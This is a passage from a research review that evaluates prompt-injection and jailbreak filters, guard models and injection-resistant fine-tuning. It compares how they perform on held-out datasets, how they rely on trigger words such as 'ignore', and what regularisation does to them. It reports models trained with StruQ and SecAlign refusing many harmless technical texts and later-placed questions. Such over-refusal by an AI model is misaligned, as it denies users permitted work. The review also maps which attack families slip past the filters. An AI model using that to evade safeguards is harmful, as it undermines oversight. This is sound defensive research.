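| Enron (business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron row is relevant to email screening. All the Enron messages are harmless, ordinary business correspondence, so an accuracy of 82.6% means that the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them. It flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a collection of harmless questions and instructions.

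Knowing the type of attack doesn't help much in predicting whether a probe will catch it. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but when Fomin left each one out in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. The results also don't carry over between models. On InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions inside tool output, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Tehabsim and colleagues found similar unevenness when they tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals. Some had a high AUC but still missed most of a particular attack family, and changes to a detector's reference data that improved detection of one family could worsen it for others.

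The gap is not just an artefact of the benchmark's many single-class datasets. Fomin still found a gap of 12.5 points in accuracy on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both classes. Duplicates do not explain the gap either. About 10.5% of the benchmark consists of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts, so a LODO classifier has already trained on some of its test prompts. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap.

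A more serious problem is that the LODO AUC pools scores from 17 separate classifiers, which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore come from shifts in whole datasets' scores rather than from worse ranking within each dataset. But the ranking clearly suffered too. On BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, all the scores come from one classifier, and the AUC was only 0.655.

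Fomin also held out whole categories, removing every dataset in a category at once. This lowered the pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points, to about 0.88. So most of the loss occurs when the source is new, and a new type of attack adds comparatively little. Accuracy fell most steeply on harmful requests, which make up less than 1% of the prompts:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
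|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so the probe did better on one when the other was still in its training data. But more varied training data evidently doesn't always improve accuracy on a given test set, since accuracy on one of the injection datasets rose by 9.9 points when the other two were also removed from training.

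All of these results come from probes, but text encoders show the same kind of drop. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa on prompts from three public datasets. Its AUC was 0.98 on new prompts from those datasets and 0.87 on a mixture of attacks and harmless instructions from two other datasets. At an FPR of 5%, recall fell from 96% to 58%, a much more alarming drop than the one in AUC. The 96% is a rough figure, even averaged over three splits, because the training set had only 694 prompts and the test set from the same sources had only 40 harmless ones. The 58% is more reliable because the test set from new sources had 384 harmless prompts.

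Akinrele and Gowda also trained a much simpler filter, a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs. On the attacks and harmless instructions from new datasets, it did far worse than RoBERTa, with an AUC of 0.67. But on another test set, which pairs injections with harmless prompts that contain typical attack vocabulary, the word-count filter had the highest F1 of all the models, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. At an FPR of 5%, another fine-tuned encoder, DeBERTa, caught slightly more attacks on this set (60% against 54%), though its result varied greatly between training splits. A conclusion about simple filters based on only one of these test sets would therefore have depended on which set was used.

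### Linear, sparse and two-layer classifiers

Fomin trained two alternatives to the linear probe. One was a two-layer neural network on the same activations. The other was also linear, but it took its input from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. On Llama-3.1-8B the list has 131,072 entries, with 47 active on average. Under LODO, the three compare as follows (the numbers of trained parameters are calculated from the sizes of the layers):

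| Classifier on Llama-3.1-8B | Trained parameters | Pooled AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on activations | about 4,100 | 0.912 | 81.8% |
| Linear, on sparse features | about 131,000 | 0.838 | 74.5% |
| Two-layer network, on activations | about 2 million | 0.841 | 80.1% |

The two-layer network matched or beat the linear probe, the smallest classifier, on 13 of the 17 datasets. Its average accuracy is lower because of one large dataset of email injections, LLMail, where it caught 45.8% of the attacks and the probe caught 71.4%. Without LLMail, its average would be slightly higher than the probe's. The network's pooled AUC is clearly worse, but pooled AUC also penalises classifiers whose scores shift from one dataset to another.

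The sparse features did badly on Llama but were more accurate than the raw activations on Gemma-3-27B, at 76.2% against 68.3%. On Llama-3.3-70B the two were close, at 81.2% for the sparse features and 83.0% for the better of two layers of raw activations. Fomin therefore treats the advantage of raw activations as a tendency of Llama rather than a general rule.

Using a simpler method than the linear probe didn't improve accuracy on average. Fomin tested one that learns no weights. It computes the mean and spread of the activation vectors for each class, then assigns each prompt to the nearer class. Its accuracy was 76.0%, nearly 6 points below the linear probe's. It raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets, but missed many more of the attacks hidden in emails and documents. Accuracy therefore didn't consistently rise or fall with capacity.

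### Does the filter just recognise the dataset?

Fomin explains the gap by first showing that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A logistic regression identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using the sparse features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In a benchmark where 11 of 17 datasets contain a single class, a filter that can identify the dataset can usually predict the label too. For instance, every Mosscap prompt is an attack and comes after the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect a password. A filter could therefore classify these prompts correctly by detecting the system prompt and ignoring what the user wrote.

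That a classifier can recognise the source doesn't prove that the safety filter relies on it. To look for such reliance, Fomin measured how much the filter's weight on each sparse feature changes when a dataset leaves the training data. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, then the retention of the feature is

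$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature's retention is its lowest weight when any one dataset is left out, divided by its weight in the full classifier. For example, a feature whose weight is 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.06 at its lowest has a retention of 0.03. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma-3-27B.

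Eight of the 14 features on Llama were active at similar rates on malicious and harmless prompts. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so someone who looked only at how often each feature fires would probably have taken them for genuine signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. Another weakness is that the definition takes the worst case over all the datasets. Nearly all attempts to extract passwords are in Mosscap, so a feature that detects them would probably lose most of its weight without that dataset, even though it detects exactly what it should. Some of the "shortcuts" may therefore be valid features that can be learned from only one dataset.

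On Llama, removing all 14 suspect features barely changed the filter's average LODO AUC on the mixed datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best separate the datasets, removed them from every activation vector, and repeated the LODO test. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points on average. The changes on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. If information about the source were separate from information about harm, removing the directions should have raised accuracy, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to partly overlap with the ones that identify harm. This is plausible, since the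 datasets differ in what kind of harm they contain as well as in style, and deleting one kind of difference also deletes some of the other.

### Seven attempts to close the gap

Researchers in domain generalisation, the study of how to train on several sources so that a classifier works on a new one, have developed many methods for this problem. Fomin tried seven fixes of this general sort, the last of them on Gemma-3-27B and the rest on Llama-3.1-8B:

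| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the filter's internal features so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best separate the datasets | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
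| Set the 22 suspect sparse features to zero | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but they are tiny compared with the drops of 16 to 25 points in accuracy on four of the six datasets above. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately and doesn't rule out that the first method would work well with other settings. That method was unstable, gaining 13 points on BIPIA and losing 9 on Mosscap. Balancing the classes was unlikely to help, because the standard probe already balanced them.

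Image recognition researchers had already seen a similar result. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight specialised methods with plain training, which pools the data from all sources and minimises the average error. They used seven collections of images, each with several domains (such as photographs, cartoons and sketches), left out one domain at a time, and trained 45,900 networks in total. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the domain left out, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised method and 65.5% for the worst. When they chose the training settings in two other ways, there was still no method that beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

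*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests a reason. Most of the specialised methods add a penalty to the training objective to shrink the gap between old and new sources (the shift gap). The penalty may do this but also raise the error on the old sources, so that the total error on new data, $E_{\text{use}}$, stays the same or gets worse.

In the image experiments, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that careful plain training beat all previously published results on the datasets they checked. They suspect that this was due to a larger network, random alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. Several of these are standard remedies for the in-distribution gap, and they apparently improved performance on new domains as well. The experiments therefore cast doubt only on the benefit of adding special methods to good ordinary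 training.

It is also hard to choose a method's settings without data from the new domain. One experiment used a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes in the test domain. When the experimenters chose the settings using data from the test domain, one specialised method had an accuracy of 70.2%, against 58.5% for plain training. When they used only the training domains, both methods had about 52%. Developers of safety filters nearly always have to choose settings without data from the new domain.

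### Ten guard models on new prompts

A guard model may score well on a public benchmark because its developers trained it on the benchmark's prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tried to get around this problem by testing ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young takes the large drops as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because they were in the training data.

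Part of the drop, however, has nothing to do with new wording. About 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, but 135 of the 145 new ones are. A guard model that lets nearly everything through gets credit for 500 harmless public prompts and for only 10 new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, passes about 97% of harmless prompts and catches about 22% of the harmful public ones. With exactly the same error rates, it would have an accuracy of 27% on the new mixture. It actually had 24.8%, so the change in mixture explains nearly all of its reported 26-point drop. The same calculation, from the published accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, is possible for the nine models with separate results:

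| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Expected on the new mixture with unchanged error rates | Drop left to explain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 57 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 43 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 36 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 52% | 24 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 52% | 28 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 8 |
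| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 38% | 8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% | 3 |

With 145 prompts, an accuracy of 33.8% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. The drops in the first five rows are too large for chance to explain, but those in the last four could easily be due mostly or entirely to chance.

The small drop for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is weak evidence in its favour, because its accuracy was only slightly better than chance on the public prompts and about equal to chance on the new ones. It was correct on only 49.9% of all harmful prompts, but it wrongly allowed just 12.5% of them. Presumably most of the remaining responses contained no verdict that Young's software could read. In 11.1% of all cases, the model wrote an ordinary chatbot answer instead of classifying the prompt. A model that fails in this way on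 both old and new prompts will show only a small drop in accuracy.

For Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, the fall is large and real, but its cause is uncertain. The new prompts may be harder, because Young wrote them to sound like legitimate professional requests, whereas many benchmark prompts are openly harmful. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the printed examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many content policies would allow that question. If a guard model follows such a policy, its low score reflects a difference in policy rather than a mistake by its own standard.

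Memorisation also seems a poor main explanation for the results on the public prompts. Across all the models, error rates were between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but about 55% on two other public collections of jailbreaks. Developers could have trained on those collections just as easily. Difficulty evidently varies a lot even among prompts that have been public for years. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts written in the same way as those in an old benchmark, with the same mixture of harmful and harmless items. If accuracy still fell sharply, memorisation would be a much more likely cause.

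*GuardNet* (2026) makes a stronger claim of memorisation about ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector, which scored an F1 of 1.0 on a test set that overlaps with public data and an F1 of 0 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. But Fomin found that the same detector caught every attempt at password extraction, 73.6% of the jailbreaks, and none of the plain harmful requests. The JailbreakBench prompts are all plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, so a detector trained to find injected instructions could easily get an F1 of 0 on them without having memorised anything.

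## Do filters learn simple cues instead of harmfulness?

To some extent, filters do learn simple cues instead of harmfulness. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector flags a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) traces the mistake to the word "ignore", which is common in attacks. Such mistakes may come from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features. But simplicity bias is also a leading explanation of why large networks generalise to new data, so it isn't obvious that developers should want to remove it.

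### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the highest possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, one threshold is enough, and the feature is as simple as it can be. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, the classifier needs four thresholds.

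Shah and colleagues built a dataset with 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. One feature separates the classes with a single threshold, and the other 49 need four. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values in the test data with random draws from its usual range, which removed its information about the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 complex features at once had no effect. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were learnable. The result also held with 249 complex features, with several kinds of network, and with an L2 penalty or dropout.

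They also tested images of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could still give 100%. The networks used the simple feature anyway and got 94% to 95% on fresh data from the same distribution. They classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly, so they presumably memorised many of the examples the simple feature got wrong. Tripling the width or adding a second hidden layer made almost no difference. So simplicity bias can cause an in-distribution gap as well as a shift gap, and extra capacity doesn't necessarily help.

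Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to expose the bias, and they only conjecture that it causes similar trouble elsewhere. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in real images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, they report that networks trained on two image collections depended on only a few directions in the input. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved for one type of dataset that the bias gets stronger late in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new data.

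### When a simple feature is a shortcut

A simple feature can also be a good one. An order to ignore all previous instructions is easy to detect, and in a message to a chatbot it usually is an attack. What makes a feature a shortcut is that it stops working on new data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules that a network might learn by how far they carry:

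| Rule | Training data | Fresh data, same source | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | works | fails | usually fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

An overfitted rule therefore produces an in-distribution gap, while a shortcut produces a shift gap. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. A safety filter can similarly rely on features specific to one dataset.

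A network learns a shortcut when a feature in the data happens to predict the label and training is biased towards that feature over the intended one. Any feature that separates the classes can reduce the standard training loss, and once the network relies on one, it gains little by learning another. Simplicity bias helps explain which feature the network learns. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that misleading features tend to be simple. This is plausible for filters, because spotting a word takes much less computation than working out what someone is trying to do. Geirhos and colleagues add that enlarging a dataset rarely removes its shortcuts.

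### The case for simplicity bias

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked at which functions a network computes before any training. Their small network had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew the network's parameters at random, up to 10 billion times, and counted how often each function came up. The theory they were testing predicts that the probability of a function $f$ satisfies

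$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the function's list of 128 outputs after compression, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A function that always answers "no" compresses to almost nothing, while a random list of answers hardly compresses at all. The counts fitted the prediction: every function that came up often had a short description.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) then weakened the bias towards simple functions to see whether generalisation suffered. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. A function picked at random from the $2^{64}$ that fit the training half perfectly does no better than chance on the test half. Ordinary networks did far better than chance when the true function was simple. In one type of network, starting from larger random weights weakens the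 preference for simple functions. Networks started this way still fitted the training half perfectly, but they made many more errors on the test half when the true function was simple. All the networks did badly on very complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues also imposed a hard cap on complexity and discarded any solution above it. The networks typically couldn't fit the training data if the cap was below the complexity of the true function. A higher cap made little difference to a network with a strong bias towards simple functions, because it rarely chose more complex ones. Restricting capacity may therefore add little, at least for the in-distribution gap, when training already favours simple functions.

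These results don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues measure simplicity by the compressed length of a function's outputs, while Shah and colleagues count the linear pieces in a boundary. But the results would be compatible even if both groups used the same definition. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the same function labels the training and test inputs, so a short rule that fits the training inputs will probably fit the test inputs too. A shortcut will probably also keep working as long as new data comes from the same source.

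If every attack in a filter's training data contains "ignore" and no harmless prompt does, flagging that word is a simpler rule than flagging attempts to override the operator's instructions. As in the punctuation example, the two rules perform equally well until the source of the data changes. A preference for simple functions can therefore shrink the in-distribution gap while leaving the shift gap unchanged or widening it.

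### Trigger words in harmless text

An early OpenAI filter for hateful, sexual and violent text learned some simple cues instead of harmfulness. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that the filter once classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The hash sign also raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets.

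They looked for such cues by deleting words from training examples that the filter flagged, as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. They compared the remaining fragments with keyword lists and the verdicts of other filters, and estimated that about 97% were unsafe. The filter therefore depended on short cues, but most of them were good indicators of unsafe content, at least in the training data.

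Li and Liu built a test for the bad ones, called NotInject. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in collections of attacks than in harmless text, and had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise weed out the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three of the remaining words. Li and Liu ran several filters on these sentences, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks. The last row is their own filter, now called PIGuard:

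| Filter | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

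ProtectAI's detector is a clearer case of reliance on trigger words than the filters in the top three rows. Its false positive rate triples on NotInject, whereas those filters also flag about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless prompts. Li and Liu call an accuracy near 50% on NotInject close to random guessing, but all the sentences in NotInject are harmless, so a filter that never flags anything would get 100%. LlamaGuard 3 rarely flags anything, and it misses most of the attacks.

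It is possible to test the effect of the words more directly by deleting them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, did this with the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words:

| Filter | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | 30.1 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% | 10.8 |
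| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 9.8 |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% | 0.9 |

Trigger words account for most of the false alarms from ProtectAI's detector and PromptGuard 2, but for hardly any of Deepset's. Deleting words can leave an odd sentence, which may set off a filter, so the true effect of trigger words could be somewhat larger. The abstract gives a much higher figure, an increase of up to 50% from a single trigger word. That figure seems to come from comparing NotInject with a different set of harmless prompts, so it also reflects any other differences between the two sets.

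LakeraGuard's results in the two tests are hard to reconcile. In the earlier test, it wrongly flagged 12.4% of all 339 sentences. Even if all the flagged sentences had contained three trigger words, the false alarm rate for such sentences would have been 37%, compared with 58.5% in the later test. LakeraGuard is a commercial product, and it or its settings probably changed between the tests.

### Models trained to refuse attacks

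The rest of the study by Li and colleagues tests language models fine-tuned to resist injected instructions without a separate filter. The models are versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with the StruQ and SecAlign methods. The results may not carry over to filters, although both kinds of training rely on examples of attacks and harmless text. Li and colleagues report biases towards position, trigger words and topic.

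In one test for position bias, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, and a question counted as refused if no answer to it could be extracted. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% of questions placed first and 89.6% of those placed second. With StruQ, the rates were 2.4% and 62.2%. In attack data, the malicious instruction typically comes after the legitimate one, so the models may have learned to treat whatever comes later as malicious.

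Llama 3 with StruQ showed an even larger jump, from 6% to 90%, but this result is less convincing. The Llama prompt put the later question in a slot reserved for outside data, and StruQ and SecAlign train models not to follow instructions from that slot. The developers may therefore have intended the model to refuse the question there. The Mistral prompt kept both questions in the user's instruction, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

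The effect of trigger words was smaller. Li and colleagues asked the models to judge whether NotInject sentences were attacks. Three of the four fine-tuned models had false-alarm rates 5 to 12 points higher than those of the original models, and the fourth had a lower rate.

The evidence for topic bias is weak. The fine-tuned models scored lower on MMLU exam questions from subjects outside their defence training, but there was no comparison with familiar subjects. For three of the four models, the reported average accuracy also equals the average from the two-question test, so much of the loss may be position bias. Some of the loss seems to be separate, because Mistral's accuracy fell from 45.5% to about 30% with either method even when the MMLU question came first.

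Li and colleagues attribute the biases to the training data. Each example is labelled only as an attack or harmless, with no indication of what makes an attack harmful. If attacks share a surface pattern that no harmless example has, a model can get a perfect training score from the pattern alone. Training doesn't penalise the model for rejecting harmless text with that pattern, because the data contains none.

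Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested models on 61 harmless technical texts with phrases such as "override timeout settings", and on attacks that avoid the usual trigger words. The original versions of Llama 3 and Mistral refused none of the harmless texts, but after StruQ or SecAlign training they refused between 25% and 71%. The training also reduced the share of disguised attacks that Llama 3 caught from 83% to 37% or less. Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, did not increase false refusals on Llama 3.1, so training a model to resist attacks doesn't have to make it refuse harmless technical text.

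### Harmless examples that look like attacks

If missing counterexamples are the cause, adding them should help. Li and Liu trained PIGuard this way. They first trained a filter on about 77,000 prompts and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the filter flagged was a cue it had learned wrongly. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts with random combinations of these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the filter from scratch with the new texts included. They also tried adding 435 attacks in formats that were rare in the original data, such as spreadsheets and log files:

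| Training data | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus 1,000 harmless lookalikes | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| Plus both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding only the extra attacks raised false alarms on NotInject by 11 points, although they made up less than 1% of the data. This fits Li and colleagues' later explanation, since more attacks without matching harmless text make the surface cues more useful in training. Adding the lookalikes as well undid this increase and slightly improved the detection of attacks. Retraining from scratch was important, because the existing filter still flagged 31.9% of NotInject when Li and Liu only continued training it on the lookalikes.

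An existing technique against shortcuts, which Li and Liu class as a form of regularisation, reduced false alarms on NotInject almost as much, to 13.3%. But the share of attacks caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

The gain on NotInject probably overstates the benefit. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the lookalikes from the same kind of instruction, so the test sentences are very similar to the new training data. The drop in false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, from 21.5% to 15.3%, is better evidence because those prompts come from other sources. PIGuard still flags 14.3% of them, which would be far too many for most services.

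OpenAI had used the same remedy in its moderation filter. Markov and colleagues filled in sentence templates that tended to set off the filter, such as "[subject] is selfish", with either a group of people, to make a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, to make a harmless one. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the average precision-recall score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Scores improved in seven of the eight categories but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence.

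Adding another 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised the score for detecting hate to 0.843, a much bigger gain than the synthetic text had given. Performance got worse when Markov and colleagues mixed in a large amount of machine-written text with unreliable labels. The remedy also didn't fully remove the bias, since words such as "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

### Do larger pretrained models rely less on cues?

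Simplicity bias could lead filters to learn simple cues instead of harmfulness, but which features are simple depends on the form of the classifier's input. No single word reliably indicates harmful intent, but a good language model may compute a feature close to harmful intent and represent it as a single direction in its activations. Simplicity bias would then favour the intended feature. But the same activations can also make shortcuts simple, because they reveal which dataset a prompt came from, as Fomin found.

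The available comparisons don't separate the effect of size from that of training. PromptGuard 1, Deepset, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard all use the same amount of computation per prompt, so they are presumably about the same size, yet the share of NotInject that they flag ranges from 12.7% to 99.1%. Training data therefore seems to make a large difference at a fixed size. GPT-4o, which is much larger, does about as well as PIGuard on NotInject and on attacks, and somewhat better on ordinary harmless prompts. LlamaGuard 3 needs about 23 times as much computation as PIGuard and almost never flags a harmless prompt because of a trigger word, but it catches only 28.3% of the attacks. Its developers trained it to detect harmful content in general rather than injections, so the low rates may not reflect its size.

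Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that the language models BERT and GPT-2 still relied on shortcuts despite pretraining on large amounts of text. Both are tiny compared with today's models, so this is weak evidence about current filters built on larger ones. A more informative experiment would train filters on the same data from several sizes of one model family and test them on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share the same trigger words. It would also need to set the filters' thresholds to give equal recall, because a filter can always avoid false alarms on trigger words by flagging fewer prompts overall.

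## Does regularisation make a filter generalise better?

The standard penalties can shrink a filter's in-distribution gap, but they have no reliable effect on its shift gap and can widen it. Changing the training data seems to help more with new kinds of data, although some of the published gains come with more false alarms. Probes have little in-distribution gap to close, since Fomin's linear probe was already nearly perfect in cross-validation.

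### Four standard methods

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $w$ is the vector of trained weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $L$ is the average loss without the penalty and $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size), each step of gradient descent becomes

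$$w \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w).$$

Every weight therefore shrinks by a small fixed fraction at each step, which is why the method is also called weight decay. A weight that only three examples support, such as one for the village of Milton, stays close to zero. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, an L2 penalty and weight decay are no longer equivalent.

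At each training step, dropout sets a randomly chosen share $p$ of a network's features to zero. No particular combination of features is sure to be present, so each feature has to be of some use on its own. After training, all the features stay on.

With early stopping, the developer checks the loss on held-out data during training and keeps the weights that gave the lowest loss. The weights of a new classifier usually start near zero and grow, so stopping early leaves them smaller, much as an L2 penalty does.

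Label smoothing replaces the training targets of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. With the original targets, a filter can always reduce its loss a little by making its correct scores more extreme. After smoothing, the loss on a harmful example is lowest at a score of 0.95 and rises if the score goes any higher.

### A shortcut that always works in training

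Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The label $y$ is +1 for harmful items and −1 for harmless ones. A linear filter reads two features: a shortcut with the value $3y$, and a true signal with the value $y$. Least squares with an L2 penalty gives the weights

$$w = \frac{(3,\,1)}{10+\lambda}.$$

On data like the training data, the output is $10y/(10+\lambda)$. If the shortcut disappears in use, the output is $y/(10+\lambda)$, and if the shortcut reverses, it is $-8y/(10+\lambda)$:

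| $\lambda$ | Shortcut works | Shortcut absent | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | $y$ | $0.1y$ | $-0.8y$ |
| 10 | $0.5y$ | $0.05y$ | $-0.4y$ |
| 90 | $0.1y$ | $0.01y$ | $-0.08y$ |

When the shortcut is reversed, the filter is wrong for every $\lambda$. When the shortcut is absent, the sign is right but the margin falls to a tenth, so a little noise from other features could easily flip the sign. Changing $\lambda$ changes the size of the weights but not which feature the filter relies on. It multiplies all the outputs by the same factor, so the ranking of the items, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

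The weights $(0, 1)$ would also fit the training data perfectly, and they would still work under both shifts. But they have length 1, compared with 0.32 for $(0.3, 0.1)$, so even a very weak penalty rules them out. How the weight is split between the features depends on their scale. If the developer first rescaled both features to the same spread, the features would get equal weights, and reversing the shortcut would make the output zero.

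Early stopping and label smoothing don't change the split either. Gradient descent from zero moves only along the direction $(3, 1)$, so stopping early gives a shorter vector in the same direction. Smoothing the targets to ±0.9 multiplies both weights by 0.9.

Dropout on the filter's inputs does change it. For a linear filter with squared error, dropping features at random has the same average effect as a penalty of

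$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2,$$

which depends on how much each feature contributes to the output, whatever its scale. In the example, the shortcut and the true signal then contribute equally. If the shortcut disappears, half the margin survives instead of a tenth. But this only works well because there is a single shortcut. With nine copies of it, the margin would again fall to a tenth. Fomin's results suggest that real shortcuts do have copies, since removing 14 suspect features barely changed the filter's performance.

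### A shortcut that sometimes fails in training

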